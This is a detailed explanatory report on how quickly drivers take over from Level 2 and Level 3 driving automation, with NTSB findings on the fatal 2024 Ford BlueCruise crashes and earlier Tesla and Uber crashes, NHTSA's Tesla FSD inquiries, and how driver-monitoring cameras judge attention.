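|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from older research on braking, between how fast a driver can respond and how fast she needs to. A driver with plenty of time checks her mirrors and settles in her seat before taking over. The average of 2.72 seconds is therefore not the fastest that drivers can take over, and a very short takeover time may indicate an emergency rather than a good design.

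Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. When researchers varied one condition within an experiment, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few experiments tested this. Surrounding traffic added about half a second. Older drivers were not consistently slower, possibly because they drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they could wait.

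Only 62 of the 520 averages came from Level 2 automation. Their mean was 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 for Level 3 and above. The two sets of experiments differed in other ways, but a statistical model that adjusted for several of these differences still estimated that Level 2 drivers were about half a second faster in an urgent situation (1.62 seconds versus 2.15). One would expect this gap if drivers told to watch the road mostly do so for the length of an experiment.

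All of these averages probably make drivers look faster than they are, because they leave out anyone who never responded. A driver who neither brakes nor steers, like some of those who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiment, has no takeover time to include. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, and the drivers who crash are mostly the slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, but they say their analysis cannot establish how much warning is safe.

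### When nobody is in a hurry

Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment on non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six people rode in a simulated car at 70 mph, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and took back control when prompted. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

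People who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median time for these unhurried takeovers was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than for takeovers under time pressure, depending on what the driver had been doing.

The slowest participant took 25.7 seconds, but could presumably have been faster in an emergency. That time still matters to the designer of a Level 3 car, who has to decide how far before the end of the automated stretch to call the driver back. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the range of times, not just the average. A warning as long as the median takeover time would be too short for half of all drivers.

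### How much warning is enough

A driver needs time to take over and then more time to complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues call this second period the takeover buffer. They propose that a Level 3 car should use cameras and other sensors to predict each driver's takeover time, then add a buffer to it. From ten studies, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of nearly nine seconds of warning.

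That total may be unreliable. It rests on the warning times that each study recommended, and in eight of the eleven studies Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest warning they had tried, or a longer one. If they had tested longer warnings, they might well have recommended them. The researchers also used different criteria. In one study, they preferred 45 seconds to 15 because elderly drivers liked it better, while in another they accepted ten seconds as a compromise between safety and efficiency.

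Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as the warning gets longer and then slowly worsen, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm. They have not measured this pattern and propose it for others to test. Better timing can help only when the car detects that it needs the driver.

### Why silent failures are harder

A driver learns from a takeover request that there is a problem and that the car will not deal with it. In a silent failure she has to judge both for herself, and it is unclear when to start measuring her response time. A stopped car may be visible in the distance for several seconds before anybody could tell that it is stationary, and several more may pass before her own car's lack of braking looks wrong.

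Drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster on average with a takeover request than without one in experiments that compared the two directly. But when Zhang and colleagues compared all the experiments together, average response times were shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because experiments without a request usually involved Level 2 systems, with participants who were supposed to be watching the road. Also, only 34 of the 520 averages came from experiments without a request.

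In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues studied silent steering errors in a simulator. Participants supervised the car round a bend in 15-second trials and pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. In each trial the researchers added a steady steering error, which ranged from negligible to severe enough to demand a rapid response. In some trials participants also had to listen for particular letters among a stream of others.

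Drivers responded more slowly to milder errors, and their response times also depended on whether they had the listening task. Mole and colleagues used the results to build a model that includes the variation between drivers and from one response to the next. It predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The response times it is based on may even be optimistic, since participants met an error every 15 seconds and so had far more reason to expect one than an owner does. They also had to correct a drift within the lane, which is a different task from recognising a stopped car.

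Earlier laboratory work found that drivers responded within one or two seconds when the need to steer was obvious, but took considerably longer to steady the car afterwards. One reason may be that steering by hand depends on a close link between where drivers look and how they move their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, the simulator study mentioned earlier, cites evidence that automated steering breaks this link and that people then drive less stably after taking over to avoid an obstacle.

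A quick response may also be too late. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which 32 people used a Level 2 system that reached its limit in a bend. They first had to put their hands on the wheel, which lengthened their steering reaction times to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. Those times are fast by the standards of this research, but all 32 drivers drifted into the oncoming lane.

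### Whether the car can stop in time

Whether a given takeover time is short enough depends on the car's speed and how far ahead the driver can see the hazard. The car keeps its speed until she brakes, and then it needs room to stop. She can stop in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

where v is the car's speed, t is the takeover time, a is the deceleration under braking, and D is the distance at which she can first see the hazard. The first term is the distance the car covers before she brakes, and the second is its braking distance.

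The Ford in the San Antonio crash was travelling at 33.4 m/s (74.7 mph). At that speed, a car braking hard at 7 m/s² needs 33.4² ÷ 14, or about 80 metres, to stop. Each second of takeover time adds another 33 metres.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 33 m | 113 m |
| 2 s | 67 m | 146 m |
| 3 s | 100 m | 180 m |
| 4 s | 134 m | 213 m |
| 6 s | 200 m | 280 m |

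These totals are slightly low because they assume full braking from the first instant. They also assume a good road surface. If a wet road limited deceleration to 4 m/s², the braking distance alone would be about 139 metres.

A short delay has a large effect. If a driver can see a stopped car from 150 metres and takes two seconds to respond, she stops with about three metres to spare. If she takes three seconds, she hits it at about 20 m/s (46 mph), because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance.

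Dividing the condition by the speed gives the time the driver needs to stop before the hazard. At 33.4 m/s, this is her takeover time plus about 2.4 seconds. A hazard that appears seven seconds ahead therefore leaves her 4.6 seconds to take over, and one that appears five seconds ahead leaves 2.6. Gold and colleagues' participants were travelling at almost exactly this speed, so a driver in the five-second group who braked 0.6 seconds later than average could not have stopped before the crash.

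If a van changes lane and reveals a stopped car three seconds ahead, the driver has 0.6 seconds to take over before it is too late to stop. That is less than the shortest average takeover time Zhang and colleagues found in any experiment, so hardly any driver could stop in time. Braking would still reduce the force of the collision.

A driver may be able to swerve when there is no room to stop. As a rough illustration, a car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves three metres, enough to clear most of a lane, in about 1.2 seconds. At 33.4 m/s it covers 41 metres in that time, about half the braking distance. The advantage of swerving grows with speed, because the distance needed to swerve rises in proportion to speed while braking distance rises with its square. Three seconds' notice would leave the driver about 1.8 seconds to start steering, which might be enough for someone alert.

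In practice she has less time than this, because the car takes time to respond to the wheel and she must straighten up afterwards. She also has to know that the lane beside her is empty. In the BMW simulator, drivers with more time were more likely to steer round the crash without braking, but the lane beside them was always free. A driver who has just looked up from a phone hasn't been watching her mirrors, so she has to check whether the lane is free or guess.

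### What the experiments leave out

De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), two of whom had done a good deal of this research themselves, argue in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that much of it bears little resemblance to real automated driving. Of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis, 96% used a simulator, and 93% of the takeover times followed a takeover request. On real roads, people supervising test vehicles often take over without a request. In an analysis the paper cites, they initiated three-quarters of the 159,840 switches from automated to manual control.

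They also question the seven-second warning. At 120 km/h, a car would have to detect the obstacle 233 metres away to give one. They ask why a car that could do that reliably would hand a potentially lethal situation to a human instead of braking. This is a strong objection to emergency handovers in Level 3 cars. It has less force for Level 2, where the driver has to act because the car has not recognised the obstacle.

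The lack of real danger could bias the results in either direction. People may respond less urgently when nothing can hurt them, or they may stay more alert because they know researchers are watching and suspect that something will happen. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles. The people in those vehicles were probably trained test drivers whose job was to watch for errors, so the average is not good evidence that ordinary drivers are quicker on the road.

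The median driving time in these experiments was 36 minutes, so participants had little chance to become drowsy or to develop the trust that grows over weeks. De Winter and colleagues therefore think that average takeover times of one to four seconds may be too optimistic. According to Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, nobody has tested people absorbed in demanding work, such as writing a complex paper.

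The month-long trials described earlier recorded drivers' habits but included no emergencies, while the test-track experiments staged an emergency after half an hour. Exposing drivers to a real hazard after weeks of use would be more informative but would put them at risk. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would approve even the BMW experiment in a real car without extreme precautions, and ask why companies should then be allowed to sell such vehicles to the public.

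### Whether practice helps

Drivers were about one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. A car at motorway speed travels 33 metres in that time. Some of the improvement probably came from expecting another request, since drivers who could anticipate one were about half a second faster even without practice. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same drivers went through several conditions, so the overall average takeover time is probably shorter than the average for a first takeover.

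Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers. The Munich simulator study offers some support, because drivers who had repeatedly met the system's limits responded faster when it later failed silently. However, these drivers practised takeovers within an experiment, whereas the benefit of a training course has to last for months.

Written information seems to help drivers less. In the forensic study, the car also braked for an obstacle that did not exist, an error that a driver can override by pressing the accelerator. Half of the 32 participants had received the information that a real car's manual gives, but 25 of the 32 failed to override the braking. At least nine of the 16 participants who had the information therefore failed, even if all 16 of the others did too.

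## What investigators found in serious crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary cars on American motorways, eight days apart, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The NTSB reported on both crashes in March 2026. It had data on where each driver was looking and, for one car, on what the sensors had detected. The NTSB names a probable cause and any contributing factors for every crash it investigates, but does not decide who is legally to blame.

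### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was travelling east through San Antonio, Texas, on his way home to Houston. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station while BlueCruise steered. His Ford was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit the back of a 1999 Honda CR-V stopped in the middle lane. The Honda overturned and its driver died. The Ford driver had minor injuries.

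Shortly before the crash, a woman driving a Chevrolet manually had come up behind the Honda and avoided it by quickly changing lanes. The NTSB rejected the idea that her lane change had revealed the Honda to the Ford driver at the last moment. She saw the collision in her mirror between 5 and 15 seconds after changing lanes, by her varying estimates, so the Ford was not directly behind her. The road was straight, dry and lit. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), which took him 12 seconds to cover.

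Braking at 7 m/s² would have taken 80 metres, as calculated above, so the driver had roughly nine and a half seconds to start braking. That is more than three times the average takeover time in the experiments.

But the Ford driver would have needed some of that time to recognise the danger. At night, a distant car looks much the same whether it is moving or parked, and the NTSB thinks the main clue would have been the growth of the Honda's image as the Ford closed in. At 1,300 feet, the image would have grown by only about 9% in the next second, compared with 38% at 400 feet. The Honda's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and a stretched bulb filament showed that a brake or parking light was on at impact, but neither the Ford driver nor the woman in the Chevrolet remembered seeing any lights. An attentive driver could have avoided the Honda, but perhaps not easily. The woman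 in the Chevrolet was steering manually and only narrowly missed it.

The Ford driver was mostly looking at the screen. The car's camera recorded his eyes on the road for about one of the last five seconds before the crash. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. Officers at the scene checked him for intoxication and found no signs of it.

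The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted and relied too much on the automation. The evidence of distraction is strong, but investigators had to infer over-reliance because he declined to be interviewed. They based that inference on his glances, two alerts he had received in the previous half-minute, and signs that he knew the system well. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles.

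Drivers of ordinary cars also look at navigation screens for too long. But someone steering by hand at 75 mph who watched the road for only one second in five would probably soon drift out of his lane, and the drift would make him look up. BlueCruise kept this car centred in its lane, so its driver had no such prompt.

The other driver, in the Honda, had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the 0.08 at which Texas law presumes a driver is impaired. The NTSB could not determine why he had stopped in the middle lane, but concluded that his drinking could have contributed.

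### Philadelphia, March 2024

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, among roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The speed limit was 45 mph, reduced from 55 for the roadworks. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out. Both died, and the woman had minor injuries.

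The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice Pennsylvania's threshold of 0.08. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital had measured 0.126 g/dL in her blood serum. The NTSB divided this figure by 1.2, because serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, then added 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL for each hour since the crash to account for the alcohol her body had eliminated. Another blood test found cannabis, which may have impaired her further, but the laboratory had no record of when the sample was taken.

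The driver was probably also using a phone. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object resembling a phone near the top of the steering wheel. The car's software classed her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds.

In this crash, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped cars. The Genesis swerved around them, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Two seconds before the Ford's impact, the Ford's sensors were still tracking a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, about 233 feet ahead and to the right. The module that stored these readings kept only the last two seconds before the crash, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis had left the Ford's lane.

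The driver's speed left her much less time to react. If no vehicle blocked her view, she could see at least 524 feet (160 metres) along the curved, sloping road. At 71 mph, she would have had to start braking within about 2.8 seconds of first seeing the Elantra to stop in time, again assuming she slowed at 7 m/s². At 45 mph, she would have had about 6.5 seconds. At her actual speed, even a sober driver with an average takeover time would barely have stopped in time.

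The driver chose her speed before the automation took over. Ford's data show the car at 77 mph nearly two minutes before the crash, while BlueCruise was on standby. She entered hands-free mode about 27 seconds later, and BlueCruise kept the car above 70 mph through the 45 mph zone. The NTSB inferred that the optional speed-limit function was off. Even if it had been on, she could have set it to allow 65 mph, because Ford let drivers choose a margin of up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

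The automation's contribution is harder to judge here than in San Antonio. Impaired drivers kill many people while driving cars without automation. In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver. The NTSB did not interview the woman and could not establish how familiar she was with BlueCruise. It inferred over-reliance from the way she probably held her phone and from an alert 26 seconds before the crash. Poor judgement caused by drinking could also explain both.

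### The probable causes and Ford's reply

For both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the first cause the NTSB listed was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction caused by over-reliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, it also cited alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and said the driver had misused the system.

The NTSB listed the inability of the car's automation and emergency braking to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, along with the Honda's position in the road. For the Philadelphia crash, it listed the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise.

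A Ford spokesperson responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores's CNN report, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford also said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations.

The claim is consistent with the NTSB's report, which found no pre-existing mechanical defect in either car. But both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so their cruise control was working as Ford intended when it did not slow for the stopped vehicles. The NTSB criticized the design because drivers could use BlueCruise without the speed-limit function, hands-free mode remained available in roadworks with a reduced limit, and drivers could turn off emergency braking while the car steered itself, although neither driver in these crashes had done so.

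### Why emergency braking did not help

The San Antonio car did not store what its sensors detected, so nobody knows whether they picked up the Honda. The Philadelphia car stored this data. Its combined radar and camera signal first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. The software gave that signal a confidence level of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The camera system never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection most likely came from the radar. The car requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help even if the warning sounded.

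Greater confidence at that moment would have made little difference. With full braking at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) over those 49 feet, the Ford would have hit the Elantra at about 61 mph. The system would have had to recognise the stopped car much earlier to prevent the crash.

No federal rule set a minimum performance standard for emergency braking when Ford built these cars, so the NTSB looked at the voluntary tests that safety organisations were using at the time. The table shows the highest speeds at which those organisations tested a car approaching a stopped vehicle.

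| Testing organisation | Highest test speed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program | 25 mph for braking, 45 mph for the warning |
| IIHS | 25 mph for braking |
| European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) | 50 mph (80 km/h) |

The Mach-E did well in all three programmes. Both crashes happened at night and above 70 mph, conditions that the NTSB concluded were probably beyond what the car's systems could handle. This explains why the cars did not brake on the motorway despite the good test results. A buyer could hardly have known about this limit, because the owner's manual says that the system detects vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, although it also warns that the system may perform worse in the dark.

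#### Braking from 146 feet

The NTSB also estimated how much it could have helped to brake earlier in the San Antonio crash. It used a federal standard that will apply to most new cars from September 2029. The standard requires cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, cars must brake, but the standard does not specify how much.

A car travelling at 62 mph on a dry, level road must start braking at least 146 feet (44.5 metres) before a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it, assuming the car decelerates at 1 g and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. The NTSB calculated that if the same car were travelling at 74 mph and started braking at the same distance, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph.

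A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. A distance just long enough to stop from 62 mph takes off 62², so a car that starts at 74 mph has this much speed left:

√(74² − 62²) = √1,632 ≈ 40 mph

Travelling 12 mph faster at the start therefore means hitting the stopped car at about 40 mph instead of stopping just short of it.

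This reduction could still save lives. The NTSB cites a study of American crash data by Doecke and others, who estimated the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. The estimate probably applies poorly to the Philadelphia victims, because one was on foot and the other was getting out of his car.

The impact speed also depends on how hard the car brakes, and would be about 49 mph at 7 m/s² from the same distance. A bigger uncertainty is whether the sensors would recognise a stationary car at night from 146 feet, a distance covered in about 1.3 seconds at 74 mph. In Philadelphia, they first detected one from a third of that distance. The NTSB calls the benefits above 62 mph speculative.

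Investigators were more confident about the Philadelphia crash. They concluded that at the 45 mph speed limit, the Ford's existing systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash, because the car had performed well in tests at similar speeds.

### Earlier crashes

Before the two Ford crashes, the NTSB had investigated four crashes of Teslas using Autopilot and one of a test vehicle operated by the ride-hailing company Uber. The table summarizes its findings on all seven.

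| Crash | Hazard | Driver's state | What the system did | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 (Tesla) | Lorry turning across the road | Inattentive | Did not brake | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver inattentive through over-reliance |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 (Tesla) | Parked fire engine, revealed when the car ahead changed lane | Inattentive | Sped up; warned about half a second before impact | Driver inattentive, over-reliant and misusing the system; Autopilot's design let him disengage |
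| Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 (Uber test vehicle) | Pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road at night | Looking at a phone | Detected her more than five seconds ahead but did not brake in time | Operator failed to monitor the road and the system because of her phone |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 (Tesla) | Barrier where the motorway divided | Probably playing a phone game | Steered out of the lane towards the barrier and sped up | Autopilot's steering error; driver distracted and over-reliant |
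| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 (Tesla) | Lorry crossing the road | Inattentive | Did not brake | Lorry driver failed to give way; car driver inattentive through over-reliance |
| San Antonio, February 2024 (Ford) | Car stopped in the lane | Looking at the navigation screen | Did not brake | Driver distracted and over-reliant |
| Philadelphia, March 2024 (Ford) | Two cars stopped in the lane | Drunk and probably using a phone | Did not brake | Driver impaired, distracted and over-reliant |

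In the Tempe crash, unlike the others, Uber was testing software meant to do all the driving, not a Level 2 car on sale to the public. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene if needed. While its software was driving, Uber disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The crash is still relevant because the operator's job was much like a Level 2 driver's, and she did not keep watching the road even though she was paid to. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor.

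The Mountain View crash is the clearest case of the automation creating the danger, because the system steered the car out of its lane. In the other Tesla and Ford crashes, the system failed to respond to something in the car's path. An attentive driver at Mountain View would have had to notice the steering error and correct it, much as participants had to in the silent-steering experiments.

Investigators cited over-reliance in the probable cause of all six Level 2 crashes, but the evidence for it varies. They had evidence of a phone game in the Mountain View crash and a record of the driver's gaze in the San Antonio crash. In other Tesla cases, the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, and investigators inferred from this that he had disengaged from driving.

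The Volvo test-track experiments show a weakness in that inference. Several drivers were looking at the obstacle but did not act because they expected the car to. An investigator who knew only that they had not braked would probably have called them inattentive. At Williston, Autopilot detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. This suggests he had left the steering to the car, but it does not show where he was looking. Whether or not he was watching the road, he would have been relying on the car too much.

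The seven crashes also cannot show how often partial automation fails or how often drivers intervene in time. The NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate, and its investigations leave out cases where the driver braked and avoided a crash.

### NHTSA's inquiries into Full Self-Driving

While the NTSB reconstructs individual crashes, NHTSA looks for defects that many vehicles may share. NHTSA has two inquiries into Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system, one about poor visibility and the other about traffic violations.

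NHTSA opened the visibility inquiry in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as fog, sun glare and airborne dust. In one, a 2021 Model Y using the system struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla's software is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA has evidence that it can fail to do so or warn too late, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article from the consumer site CarComplaints.com. In some incidents, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

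The system can fail without warning the driver in the same conditions where she sees least. Tesla updated the detection software, but NHTSA remained concerned.

In March 2026, NHTSA raised this inquiry from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis covering more than 3.2 million vehicles. By then it was examining nine crashes. *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, from the trucking magazine Land Line, explains that a preliminary evaluation asks whether there may be a safety defect. NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis when its information suggests the problem may be real and significant. This step can lead to a recall, but it does not mean NHTSA has found a defect. Outsiders can check little of the investigation because nearly all of the 55 documents on its web page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

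The inquiry into traffic violations began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million vehicles, essentially every Tesla equipped with the system. NHTSA had collected 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, such as running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December 2025 it was investigating 62 complaints, according to Ott's Associated Press report, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Regulators said many drivers in accidents had received no warning before the car behaved erratically. Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

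That defence is stronger for some errors than for others. A driver may have a few seconds to brake after seeing the car fail to slow for a red light, but much less time to react if it suddenly turns into the wrong lane. The complaints are drivers' accounts, and NHTSA has not yet established what happened in each case.

The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (July 2026) is the fullest recent account of both inquiries. It links the original 58 incidents to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, and mentions no outcome for either inquiry. Without a reported closure or recall, both are best treated as open in December 2026, though their status may have changed since July.

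### The crash in Katy, Texas

A crash in June 2026 shows why early reports that automation was on should be treated with caution. On the evening of 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street with a 30 mph limit in Katy, near Houston, at more than 70 mph and drove into a brick house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The 44-year-old driver told police that he had the self-driving software on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out while using Autopilot.

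Three days later, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI work, gave a different account. He wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had kept it pressed even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At that point the public had only the accounts of the driver and the manufacturer, each of whom had reason to blame the other.

The recorded data support Tesla on the main point. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account released on 15 July, the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The driver was right that he had switched the system on, but the system did not set the speed at which the car hit the house.

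The preliminary account may change, and the data do not show whether he pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or while losing consciousness. The police report said he was not drunk. NHTSA is also investigating the crash. Its investigation is one of 46 special investigations into Tesla's driver-assistance technology that the agency has opened in the past decade, according to the Associated Press.

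In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) describe filings to NHTSA that list one of the two systems as engaged. Manufacturers must report serious crashes if the system was in use at any point within 30 seconds of the crash, so the rule also covers crashes in which the driver had just overridden the system. The published filings are redacted, and "engaged" alone does not show whether the car missed a hazard, the driver was looking away, or the driver had a foot on the accelerator.

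## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

A driver monitoring system cannot measure attention directly, so it checks for a sign that usually accompanies attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes turned towards the windscreen, and issues an alert when that sign has been missing for too long. The Ford in the San Antonio crash had a camera pointed at its driver's face, and its software classed him as attentive even though he looked at the road for only one second in total during the last five seconds before the crash.

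### Hands on the wheel

In the older method, a sensor measures torque, the twisting force the driver applies to the steering wheel. If the software registers no torque for a set time, it treats the driver as having let go. According to the NTSB, the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise displays a message after 15 seconds without torque, followed by more urgent alerts. A car at 70 mph covers about 470 metres in that time.

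Steering-wheel torque is an imperfect measure of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, and one who is watching the road with a hand resting lightly on the wheel may apply too little force to register. The second problem was common in the month-long study of Tesla drivers described earlier. The NTSB has asked six carmakers that relied on torque alone to develop a better method. It rates five of their responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

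### Eyes on the road

A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. The Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column, and software uses its images to estimate which way the driver's head and eyes are pointing. The software then assigns their gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or a footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only if they are looking at the windscreen.

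The Ford's estimate of where the driver is looking can be wrong by about four degrees. At the bottom edge of the windscreen, roughly 90 centimetres from her eyes, that is less than 7 centimetres, so the software can usually tell whether she is looking at the road or the central screen. At 100 metres, the same error is about 7 metres, or two lanes, so the software can't tell which vehicle ahead she is looking at, or whether she is looking at any of them.

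Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the rulebook of the European safety-rating programme, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver's head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Lizard movements are harder to detect, and the San Antonio driver appears to have been making them. A still image from two seconds before impact shows his head facing forward and turned only slightly to the right, while the gaze record shows him looking at the central screen. A system that tracked only his head might have missed the glance.

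When the driver looks away from the windscreen for five continuous seconds, the Ford's software displays a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If she is looking at the instrument panel, the chime sounds only if she still hasn't looked up three seconds after the warning appears. After that the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert she can feel. If she still does not respond, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it can detect the lane markings and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops if it cannot detect the markings.

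These checks are meant to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate function for drowsiness, but it works by detecting irregular steering by the driver, so it doesn't help a driver who grows sleepy while BlueCruise is steering.

### The glance record from San Antonio

Looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds is normally enough to reset the Ford's timer to zero. The table shows the result of applying that rule to the driver's last five seconds, alongside a running total of the time he spent looking away. The first glance is assumed to have begun when the recording did.

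| Where he looked | For how long | Timer at the end of the glance | Total time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 4.0 s |

The timer never passed 1.6 seconds, far below the five needed to set off an alert. For the same behaviour, the running total reached four seconds out of five, and only that column makes the behaviour look dangerous.

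Each of his glances at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the limit NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car displays. That limit suits a driver who looks down once and then watches the road for a while. But this driver looked up for less than half a second each time, which the NTSB considers too short to recognise the stopped Honda as a hazard.

The system had alerted him twice for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road, and he still had more than five seconds to start braking. The alert did not escalate, so he presumably looked up, but within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. The alert did not indicate that anything was in his lane.

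Earlier in the trip, he had twice received messages to put his hands back on the wheel as BlueCruise left hands-free mode, and both times he did so within two seconds.

### Adding up the glances

Euro NCAP gives carmakers points for detecting repeated short glances as well as long ones. Under its standard definition, a driver is distracted after looking away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, although carmakers may propose other methods. The four seconds in the table are well short of 10, so whether the San Antonio driver would have met this definition depends on what the driver did before them.

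The NTSB puts his time looking away at 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30. It adds the four seconds to the two longer looks away that had set off the alerts, each of which lasted at least five or eight seconds:

4 + 5 + 5 = 14 seconds, or 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 seconds

This total is probably too high, because an alert sounds at the end of a look away. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so only about the last second of the look that triggered it fell within the 30 seconds. Excluding the earlier part leaves 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches Euro NCAP's threshold. The true figure may be higher, since the driver may have glanced away at other times.

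Whether the driver would have been warned also depends on what resets the count. According to the NTSB, which cites an earlier edition of the rules, the count resets when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Euro NCAP's current *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has each carmaker declare its own minimum. None of the driver's last three glances at the road lasted two seconds. But at least 13 seconds passed between the first alert and the look away that led to the second, and he may well have watched the road for two of them, which would have been enough to reset the count under a two-second minimum.

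If he did not, the count would have reached ten seconds by the time the Ford's second alert sounded. If he did, the count would have restarted and might have reached ten only in the last few seconds, or not at all. A system following Euro NCAP's rule would clearly be better at detecting what he was doing, but it is much less clear that it would have saved the Honda's driver.

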